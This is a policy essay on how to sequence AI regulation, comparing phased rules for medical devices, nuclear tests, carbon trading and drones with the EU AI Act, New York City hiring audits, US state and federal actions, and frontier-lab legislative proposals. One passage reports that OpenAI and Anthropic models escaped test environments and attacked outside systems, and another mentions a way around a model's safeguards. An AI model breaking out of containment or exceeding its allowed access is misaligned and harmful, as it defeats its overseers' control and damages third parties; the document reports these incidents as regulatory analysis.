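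The FDA's caution had some value. The agency moved 45 of the 117 device types to a lower class, so demanding full approval for everything in 1976 would have wasted a lot of money and perhaps removed useful devices from hospitals. It could still have started with the 15 types it considered most dangerous.

### Nuclear tests

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 differs from the other cases because a treaty is not a regulator. It had no staff to assign, and the governments that signed it had enough experts. They left underground tests out of the ban because they could not agree on how to verify compliance.

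The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent eight years trying to agree on a ban on nuclear tests. Each could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but an underground one can look like a small earthquake. The United States therefore insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, which rejected them as spying. When the negotiators left underground tests out of the proposed ban, "the inspection issue went away", according to *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*. They then agreed in less than a month to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

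The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had been harming people. But the nuclear powers kept developing new weapons by testing underground. About three quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground, most of them after 1963. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race, though it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive.

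Even the distinction between the two kinds of test was hard to enforce. In December 1970, an American test code-named Baneberry, conducted hundreds of feet underground, sent up a cloud of radioactive dust 8,000 feet high. The treaty forbids underground tests that spread debris beyond a country's borders, but the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" by which Washington and Moscow avoided publicly accusing each other of possible breaches.

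A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, it stalled in the US Senate for years amid arguments about Soviet cheating and came into force only in 1990, after American and Soviet scientists had measured explosions at each other's test sites. In 1988, other countries proposed extending the 1963 treaty to all tests, but the United States opposed the change.

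The UN General Assembly adopted a comprehensive test ban treaty in September 1996, 33 years after the partial one. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that 179 countries have ratified it, but it cannot take effect until several others do, including the United States and China. The big nuclear powers have stopped testing anyway. The United States, Russia and Britain carried out their last tests in the early 1990s, and France and China in 1996. North Korea is the only country to have tested since 1998, most recently in 2017.

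This restraint is voluntary and may not last. In late 2025, the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). Experts were unsure whether President Trump's instruction to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons" meant explosions or missile flights, according to *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025).

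It is doubtful that the partial treaty brought the comprehensive one closer. The end of the Cold War better explains the timing. Scientists became much better at telling explosions from earthquakes, but mainly because governments had funded research on that problem since the late 1950s, not because of what they learned from monitoring the atmosphere. The partial treaty may even have delayed the full one. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) credits the partial treaty to protests about the effects of testing on health and the environment, and the tests it still allowed gave people much less to protest about.

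The partial nuclear test ban treaty was probably still worth signing, because the realistic alternative in 1963 was no treaty and more fallout. Banning atmospheric tests also didn't take inspectors away from monitoring underground ones. An AI regulator faces a different choice when the same twenty people could either audit hiring software or test frontier models.

### The EU carbon market

In the EU's carbon market, governments set a cap on total emissions and issue one permit for each ton of carbon dioxide under it. Companies must hand in enough permits to cover their emissions, and can buy more from companies with some to spare.

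The EU had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to limit its emissions from 2008 to 2012, and it had almost no experience with emissions trading. Ellerman and Joskow (2008), in *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective*, describe the trial from 2005 to 2007 as a rehearsal, meant mainly to build the system and learn how to run it. The trial covered power stations, heavy industry and other large boilers and furnaces, about 12,000 sites that produced roughly half of the EU's carbon dioxide. Companies can calculate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns, and large sites are easier to monitor than millions of cars and homes.

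The emissions were measurable, but nobody had systematically measured them site by site. Governments had to put together past figures in a hurry, partly from poor data. The rest of the system was also rushed, and on the first day of trading only Denmark had a working registry to track permits.

Each government proposed its own cap, subject to the European Commission's approval. Together the caps were only one or two percent below expected emissions, while weather and economic growth could move actual emissions by five to ten percent. A surplus of permits was therefore quite likely even with good data. According to the European Wind Energy Association (EWEA, 2007), companies also lobbied for generous caps, and the Commission said it had been lenient about this to get the market started. Poland, for example, had permits for about 239 million tons a year, but its sites emitted only 203 million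 in 2005.

Traders did not know about the surplus until countries began to publish verified emissions for 2005. IEMA (2006) reports that the price of a permit then fell from €30 on April 24, 2006 to €11.50 on May 2. It later fell almost to zero because companies could not save permits from the trial for use after 2007.

Ellerman and Joskow call this restriction a major design flaw, but it also kept any failure in the trial from spoiling the second stage, as the EU intended. Ifri's *Which Lessons Have We Learned from the 2005-2007 Trial Phase* notes that with three months of the trial left, a permit cost about 10 cents, while a contract for one to be delivered in December 2008 cost about €20. Traders evidently expected the second stage to be stricter.

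The European Commission used verified emissions figures from the trial phase of the EU's carbon market to judge governments' proposed caps for 2008 to 2012. It cut the total to 13% below the trial's cap and 6% below actual emissions in 2005. Poland's cap fell to 202 million tons, just under what its sites had emitted. Poland and eight other countries challenged their caps in court but kept taking part in the market while they waited for a ruling. Without verified figures, the Commission would have had to argue over each government's forecasts.

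The trial also cut emissions a little. Ellerman and Buchner (2008) found in *Over-allocation or abatement* that emissions in the first two years were about 3% below the number of permits. Part of that gap came from companies polluting less, and they roughly estimate that the market cut emissions by 50 to 100 million tons a year. But power companies also raised prices to reflect the value of permits they had received for free.

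The carbon market is the clearest success among the four cases, partly because its second stage used the same registries, auditors and monitoring rules on mostly the same sites. The recession of 2008 and 2009 soon created another surplus of permits despite the good data. Extending the market to harder sectors took far longer than tightening it. The EU did not adopt a carbon market for road transport and buildings until 2023, and companies in those sectors do not yet have to hand in permits.

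### Drones

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began its rules for commercial drones with the simplest flights. Its 2016 rule allowed drones of up to 55 pounds to fly by day, within the operator's sight (AIN, 2026). An operator who can see a drone can steer it away from other aircraft, so the FAA did not have to decide how a drone should avoid them by itself. In 2021 it also allowed some flights over people and at night.

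A company that wants to fly a drone beyond the operator's sight generally needs an individual waiver. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* considers this rule appropriate for the low-risk flights the FAA had in mind in 2016, but a serious limitation after a disaster, when an inspection may have to cover dozens of miles.

The FAA started work on a general rule for longer drone flights in about 2021 and proposed one in August 2025. It missed the February 1, 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final version. DroneXL (2026) blames a dispute about which aircraft should give way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that were not broadcasting their position would usually have to yield to drones. In late January the FAA asked for more comments on this, due ten days after the deadline for the final rule, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Reopens Debate on Drones Flying Beyond Pilot's Line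 of Sight* (2026).

The FAA sent its final Part 108 rule to the White House for review on July 10 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). AirData, which sells software to drone operators, expected at the time that the rule would be published in late 2026 or 2027.

Ten years of simple drone flights did not settle who gives way, because the question hardly arises when an operator can see the drone and move it. The FAA probably learned more from the waivers, since they involved the flights that the new rule will cover. An AI regulator could similarly learn more from a few supervised frontier tests than from many audits of hiring software.

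### What brought the second stage

| | Left for later | In the meantime | What pushed the second stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Full approval of older high-risk types | Companies kept selling them | Deadlines without penalties, then orders that bound companies | Finished after 43 years |
| Nuclear tests | Underground explosions | Governments kept testing | No date, then the end of the Cold War | A treaty after 33 years, not in force |
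| Carbon market | Caps below actual emissions | Companies cut emissions slightly | A fixed date tied to Kyoto | On time, after three years |
| Drones | Routine flights beyond the operator's sight | Companies needed a waiver | Industry demand and a missed deadline | A final rule under White House review in July 2026 |

Deadlines worked when companies lost something by missing them. The FDA missed its 1995 deadline and the FAA missed its 2026 one, and neither agency suffered much for it. But makers of metal-on-metal hips that had not applied by May 18, 2016 had to stop selling them, and European companies could not use their old permits after 2007.

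A law that started AI oversight with hiring software could copy this by setting a date after which no company may release a frontier model without an outside evaluation, even if the overseer had not finished its own rules. If no valid evaluation existed by then, the law would either stop all releases or encourage worthless paperwork. Under the FDA's hip order, companies that applied on time could keep selling while the agency reviewed their evidence. A similar compromise would be reasonable for AI models already on sale, but riskier for new ones with unknown capabilities.

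None of the four cases had an automatic trigger, meaning a measured event that starts the second stage. One might have helped with hip implants, if the FDA had been required to demand full approval once the failure rate in a registry passed a set level. For AI, the trigger could be the first time a model completes a particular cyber range without help. A measured trigger would suit cyberattacks, but a fixed date is better for risks that nobody can measure well, such as loss of control.

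The second stage also needs supporters. Delivery companies want the new drone rule because it will let them do something that now requires a waiver. Makers of older medical devices had little reason to want a second stage, and future patients did not know they would be harmed. Frontier AI developers also have little reason to want one as long as they can release a model without approval.

The carbon trial is the most useful precedent for AI oversight, if the overseer's trial covers frontier developers from the start. The overseer would require them all to run the same tests and report the results in the same format, then use those results to set stricter limits a year or two later. The comparison is imperfect because companies can calculate carbon emissions from fuel use but cannot similarly calculate the risk of losing control of an AI model. A few years of slightly excessive emissions also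 do little damage compared with an AI catastrophe.

The history of the 510(k) review applies directly to AI. Developers release new versions every few months, and an overseer short of testers would be tempted to approve a model because it resembles one that has already passed. But a model's abilities can change greatly even when its version number changes little, as happened in the cyber tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

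## AI rules that have been phased in so far

Governments have been writing laws specifically for AI for only about five years, so there is less evidence from these laws than from medical device regulation or carbon trading, but it bears more directly on how to regulate AI. The EU regulates both frontier models and hiring software. Surprisingly, its rules for frontier models started on time, while its rules for hiring software were delayed.

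### The EU's timetable

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and legislators planned to apply it in stages over three years.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
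| High-risk AI built into products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The EU AI Act began with bans on practices such as harmful manipulation and unfair scoring of people, which a legislature can forbid without waiting for a technical standard. Duties for developers of general-purpose models came next, a year before the AI Office could fine them, which gave the office time to hire staff. Rules for high-risk uses came last. The order seems to reflect preparation time at least as much as estimated harm.

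Two years was too little time to prepare for the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act. The Act describes companies' duties in general terms, and companies rely on detailed technical documents called harmonised standards to find out how to meet them. The European standards bodies missed their autumn 2025 deadline for these standards and then expected to deliver them at the end of 2026 at the earliest, according to DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*. The European Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

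National governments were also late to name the authorities that would enforce the rules, which they had to do by August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries. By mid-June, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the law, counted nine countries that had named both of the required authorities, 12 that had done so only in part and six that had named none. Hanane Taidi, whose trade body represents the companies that check products against the Act, complained in Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that these companies could not get official recognition until the authorities existed.

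Hiring software turned out to be easy to measure, but the rules for it were hard to administer. An auditor can calculate a selection rate in an afternoon, but the Act's high-risk duties also cover risk management, data quality, human oversight and record-keeping, and they apply to eight very different areas. Enforcing them takes 27 governments and many standards. The rules for frontier models needed one office, a code of practice and the attention of a few developers. This is a reason to start with frontier models regardless of how dangerous they are. It is a modest reason, because rules can start on time without making models safer.

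### From a trigger to fixed dates

In November 2025, the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other compliance tools. The rules would apply to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that these were available, and to AI in products after 12 months. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the proposal also set backstop dates, December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, when the rules would apply whether or not the tools existed. The older regulators lacked an automatic trigger of this kind.

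Telecoms companies wanted to wait a full year after the standards were ready, while CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, preferred fixed dates (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept the two backstop dates and dropped the trigger. A Parliament spokesperson told Pinsent Masons that they hoped this would make the rules clearer and more predictable (*Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*).

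Dropping the trigger could only make the rules start later. If the Commission had confirmed the standards on January 1, 2027, for example, the rules for hiring software would have applied from July 1 instead of December 2. A five-month delay is probably worth accepting to give companies a date they can plan around, especially as the trigger would have encouraged lobbying over whether the standards were good enough.

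A legislature can still postpone a fixed date. The law that postponed the high-risk rules came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. That was six days before the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied. Companies lost nothing when standards bodies and governments missed their deadlines, and they gained 16 months. They may reasonably expect another postponement in 2027 if the standards are late again.

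Consumer groups objected to the delay from the start. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without the person ever knowing. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called the wider package deregulation that would benefit big technology companies almost exclusively. Critics also objected to how the Commission reached its decision. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but did no separate impact assessment, saying the changes were "technical in nature". An impact assessment would have been the natural place to estimate whatever harm the rules would have prevented during the 16-month delay.

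The argument for the delay is that without it, companies would have had legal duties they did not know how to meet. This is close to the overloading that Pritchett and colleagues describe in poor countries. The argument is persuasive for a duty such as ensuring adequate data quality, but less so for simple steps, such as telling applicants that software will judge them, which could have taken effect before the other duties.

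A narrow rule can start quickly. The same law added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and the ban took effect in December 2026, less than five months after the law itself. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* reports that members approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

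### The first EU investigations

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and already had a possible case. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic also said that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

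It is unclear whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October, and legal experts shared it. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption protects the companies, the Act has a serious gap, because a model can escape its developer's control before it is released.

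An overseer that had spent these years on hiring software would have found that gap much later. Legislators can still close it, and nobody has reported a catastrophe resulting from it. But the Commission learned of the breaches after the companies disclosed them, so the case does not show that the AI Office can discover a danger on its own.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is about as close as any AI law comes to a purely tractability-first approach. It covers one use of AI and relies on one of the easiest metrics in the field. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

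For tools that select people, the auditor calculates the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, though it may still be liable under federal discrimination law.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Even among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

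The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

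The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues' *Auditing Work*, said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a bad result has reason to hide it, because the published figures could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's maximum fine of about $547,500 a year.

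Missing data can hide bias even in an honest audit. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits and showed that, for many of the tools, the ratio between groups' selection rates could be below 0.8 once applicants of unknown race or sex were counted. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84. If it also rejects 20 women who did not state their sex, the true selection rate for women is 42 out of 120, or 35%, and the ratio falls to 0.7.

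The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection missed some of these problems, which a capable regulator might have caught. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit of the department by the state comptroller, published in December 2025. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints from the public, but three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It also did not use its workbook for enforcing the law or consult the city's technology office, though both were available to it.

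After two years, the department was still missing most of the problems in documents that were already public, which is evidence against the idea that an institution will become competent if it starts with something easy. But the law was not a fair test of that idea, because it gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative or to demand a company's records, and it put no duties on the vendors that build most of the tools. Measurement was mature, but tractability also depends on legal power, which the department lacked. The city also did not plan a harder second stage, so the law cannot show whether easy cases lead to difficult ones.

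The law created a market for auditors, and researchers have identified fixes for its failures, such as a central register of audits in a standard format. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools. If its reviews of the next 32 companies are much better, that will be some evidence that an overseer can learn from an easy task after a poor start.

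### China's narrow rules

China has regulated one technology at a time. Rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, rules for synthetic media such as deepfakes in January 2023, and rules for generative AI in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which already policed online content, led the work on all three.

*“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) treats this history as a warning about regulating too early. The agency issued its synthetic media rules on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within a year it needed new rules, and the official term for the technology, "deep synthesis", had become obsolete.

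The same dates can also support the case for narrow rules. China had binding rules for chatbots less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's rules for hiring software will not apply until more than six and a half years later. A narrow rule goes out of date quickly, but a government can also replace it quickly without reopening its other rules.

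The Chinese order is hard to classify as either risk-first or tractability-first. Deepfakes and chatbots rank low on most Western lists of catastrophic risks, but the Chinese government worries a great deal about anything that could sway public opinion, so it may have started near the top of its own list. It also started with what its content regulator already knew how to handle. None of the three sets of rules is mainly about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

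Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file information about them with the regulator, and later rules extended this requirement to synthetic media and generative AI. Officials who review thousands of filings have probably learned something about how the systems work. Using one process for all three technologies is roughly what we would expect if that knowledge carried over from one to the next, but the regulator may simply have found it convenient. It publishes lists of filings but not its reasoning, so outsiders cannot compare early reviews with later ones. Any expertise is likely to be in controlling what a chatbot will say, which is not much help in finding out whether a model can break into a network.

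### Disclosure laws in American states

California considered stricter rules before it settled on disclosure. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of very large models take precautions against catastrophes and undergo audits. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in a 2025 report they recommended transparency, partly to gather the evidence needed for stricter rules. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state and publish the safety policies that Brundage criticises. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also puts disclosure first.

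These laws put the highest risks first by covering catastrophic harm from frontier models, but they start with duties that are easy to meet, much as the EU's carbon market did.

Like New York City's law, California's SB 53 relies on disclosure, but it avoids the New York law's worst mistake, which was to make coverage depend on how employers describe their own decisions. SB 53 covers developers based mainly on their revenue and how much computing power they use for training. People know roughly which companies these are, so they would notice a missing safety policy. But California's developers write their own promises, and no outsider has to check that they keep them, while New York's employers have to publish a number that auditors calculate in a standard way.

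SB 53 is less than a year old and the RAISE Act does not apply yet, so neither can show whether disclosure leads to stricter rules. To follow the carbon market's example, a state would have to use the safety policies and incident reports it collects to set minimum requirements. If the states have only collected documents after several years, disclosure will look more like the final stage than the first.

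### The federal order and the ban on Anthropic's models

The American federal government hurried to address frontier models after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) reviewed the statutes that might let a president force developers to submit models for testing and found none that clearly would. The most plausible was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is mainly meant to get industry to supply what national defence needs. They suggested that companies voluntarily submit their models to CAISI two or three weeks before release, so that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could help others prepare.

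President Trump signed an executive order on June 2. As Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it directs security agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability and a framework in which developers may ask whether an unreleased model meets that benchmark. The government can then test the model for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Cyberattack is the grave risk with the most mature tests, so the order as written satisfies both the risk-first and the tractability-first view.

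CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency share responsibility for the testing. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The Treasury knows about threats to banks but has little expertise in AI risks more generally. The order gave the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only a consultative role in designing the tests.

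But the Commerce Department acted first. On June 12, before the testing process could have been running, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Another company had apparently told the government about a way around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Anthropic found the order so complicated to enforce that it withdrew both models for everyone.

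*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) states that the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation, although Anthropic said officials had tested the model earlier and assured the company it was safe. Fable returned some weeks later with tighter guardrails, after private negotiations.

OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The same day, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of approved organisations, according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. The administration allowed a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in July. In early August it reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it.

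Critics with very different politics call the result a de facto licensing system, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the libertarian Cato Institute, where Londoño works, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The administration's best reply is that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing and that OpenAI agreed to the limited release. The critics have the stronger argument, because a developer that has just watched the government shut off a rival's products is not really free to refuse. OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

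The critics disagree about the remedy. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Londoño dislikes any approval system modelled on the FDA, but considers the current system worse in some ways, because the FDA has to give technical reasons that a company can challenge.

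Secrecy also makes the benchmark less useful as a rule, because a developer cannot design a model to stay below a classified threshold. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But the government could probably still describe in general terms what level of skill it considers too dangerous.

The episode shows that a government can stop the release of a frontier model within days, without a new statute. It does not show whether the ban prevented any attacks. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so had done "no preparatory work" and hired none of the experts they needed, PYMNTS reported. If he is right, the trouble in June came more from starting so late on the gravest risk than from putting it first. With a finished benchmark and a few dozen testers,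 the government could have checked the reported flaw in Fable before deciding whether to ban it.

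## The order implied by current proposals for frontier AI

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for how Congress should oversee frontier AI developers. Both plans address catastrophic risks from frontier models and leave biased hiring to other laws, so both put the highest risks first. But an overseer still has to decide whether to begin by making developers disclose what they know, testing their models, or stopping dangerous releases. Requiring disclosure takes the least expertise, and stopping a release takes the most because the overseer has to defend that decision against a company with a great deal to lose.

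### Testing without a veto

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, reproduces OpenAI's blueprint in full with a critical commentary. OpenAI wants Congress to start by turning the disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois into a national law. Developers would assess severe risks, publish what they found, report serious incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. Congress would also preempt state laws on the same risks, so states could no longer enforce them.

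Meanwhile, the government would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before release. OpenAI says CAISI should take on new duties gradually, each with the staff and money to carry it out. Pritchett and colleagues would probably approve, since they warn against overloading new institutions.

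OpenAI's plan has no later stage in which CAISI could block a release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release it anyway.

Khan objects that this rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Suppose developers submitted three models a month and CAISI could finish evaluating only two. One model a month would be released without a completed evaluation, and a developer that expected bad results would have a reason to submit its model when the queue was long. Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead of granting permission automatically. That seems better, though an agency that was always short of staff would then delay safe models too.

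OpenAI argues that several sources of expertise are better than one gatekeeper, and Khan accepts that keeping a government censor out of the process has some value. But for the gravest risks, publishing CAISI's warning may not be enough, because a developer could release the model anyway and a lawsuit would not undo a resulting epidemic.

### Testing with a power to block

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published eight days later would give the government a way to stop a release. It covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Developers would publish a safety policy, a report on each significantly more capable model, and an assessment of their overall risk every six months. They would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law passing.

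Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains the order in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with the framework. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might become dangerous, but unclear how the dangers would appear or how to test for them. Detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the main risks, so Anthropic supported disclosure laws, which would produce evidence for stricter rules later. Amodei thinks Mythos has now supplied that evidence, and he wants an overseer modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory third-party testing and the power to block or reverse a release.

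Amodei does not yet propose stricter rules, for the same reason. The most powerful systems may eventually resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and would then need such rules, but he thinks they would be as hard to design today as the current proposal would have been in 2024. Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy gives this argument some support. Amodei writes that if a policy sets a fixed list of requirements for future models, the requirements that matter little can easily take up 95% of the compliance work, while the list misses some of the biggest risks.

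But Congress can take several years to act, as Amodei points out. If each stage has to wait for clear evidence and then for a new law, it will start late. Amodei fears that even current efforts are at least a year behind the technology. The delay was tolerable for cyberattacks because defenders could use Mythos too, but he expects severe biological risks to be harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage. Congress could write the next stage into the law now, with a date or a measured event to start it, but neither company proposes this.

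Anthropic presents several options for an overseer's power to block models. Under the most restrained, the overseer could block a model only if the developer had not published the required reports, the evaluator was unqualified or not independent, the evaluator had too little time or access, or an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The first three grounds require no proof that the model is dangerous. The EPA's regulatory output on air toxics rose sharply after Congress relieved it of a similar burden of proof. But because the overseer could not act on its own opinion of a model's danger, it could not block a dangerous model that a qualified evaluator had mistakenly cleared.

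### What the proposals assume

Khan's main criticism of OpenAI's blueprint is that its duties form a sequence, though it presents them as a list, and many of the early steps are missing. The blueprint relies on tests, definitions and auditors that do not exist yet. Two of its four main areas, loss of control and AI that improves itself, have no accepted measurement. Anthropic's framework has the same weakness because its four areas are almost the same.

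Khan wrote this in June, and METR has since estimated how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, which is useful to a government that wants to know what is happening but too imprecise for a legal limit. Anthropic's plan partly avoids this problem because the evaluator would review the developer's whole argument about risk and say where it disagreed, which a competent reviewer can do even with immature tests. A government would find it much harder to defend blocking a release on the basis of such a review.

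Reporting rules also depend on how an incident is defined. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later the definition of a reportable incident is still not settled. Anthropic would count a loss of control as reportable if it caused death or injury. By that definition, the developers whose models escaped from tests in 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems would probably not have had to report a loss of control.

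Khan considers disclosure the most ready part of OpenAI's blueprint, since companies' existing safety policies, the California law and the EU's code of practice could serve as templates. Even disclosure needs some oversight, because each developer would write its own report and decide what to leave out. Khan wants developers to file an unredacted copy with a regulator, who could check whether the omissions were justified.

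Proposals also differ on who should do the testing. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify private assessors and help create a market for them. But Khan counts only about five frontier developers, few enough for the government to assess directly, which might be faster and more independent. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would also start with the government. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that officials gradually hand the work to private assessors if a healthy market develops, while keeping the authority to step in when those assessors fail.

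This order makes sense for independence, but the government would have to hire the testers first, and METR pays far more than public agencies usually can. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would start with access instead. It would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine frontier models at least 21 days in advance, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. A legislature can create a right of access quickly, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that a small team can learn a lot from such access.

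### The FRONTIER Act

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have required outside audits of frontier developers, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. It would also have preempted some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

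In July, Obernolte introduced a separate bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and phase in the rules as follows.

| Power or duty | When it would start |
|---|---|
| Emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model | At once |
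| Preemption of state laws on catastrophic risk | At once |
| Public report on each new frontier model | At once |
| Federal rules for safety policies and for licensing verifiers | Within 180 days |
| Published safety policies and yearly audits of whether developers follow them | After one year |
| Independent verification that the largest developers' safeguards are adequate | One year after the first verifier gets a licence |

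The bill's strongest power comes first, before the overseer has had time to develop expertise. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days, without a technical assessment, after making a preliminary judgment that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need written reasons and would last 90 days, but it could be renewed. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which is far below the million deaths in the Delphi survey of experts.

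Having an emergency brake before a full set of tests is reasonable. The time limits reduce the harm a mistake could do, and written reasons would have improved on the government's handling of Anthropic's models in June. But the Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment for a final order only after publishing methods for one. A Secretary who published no methods would face fewer constraints, which is the wrong incentive for an institution that is supposed to be learning to measure.

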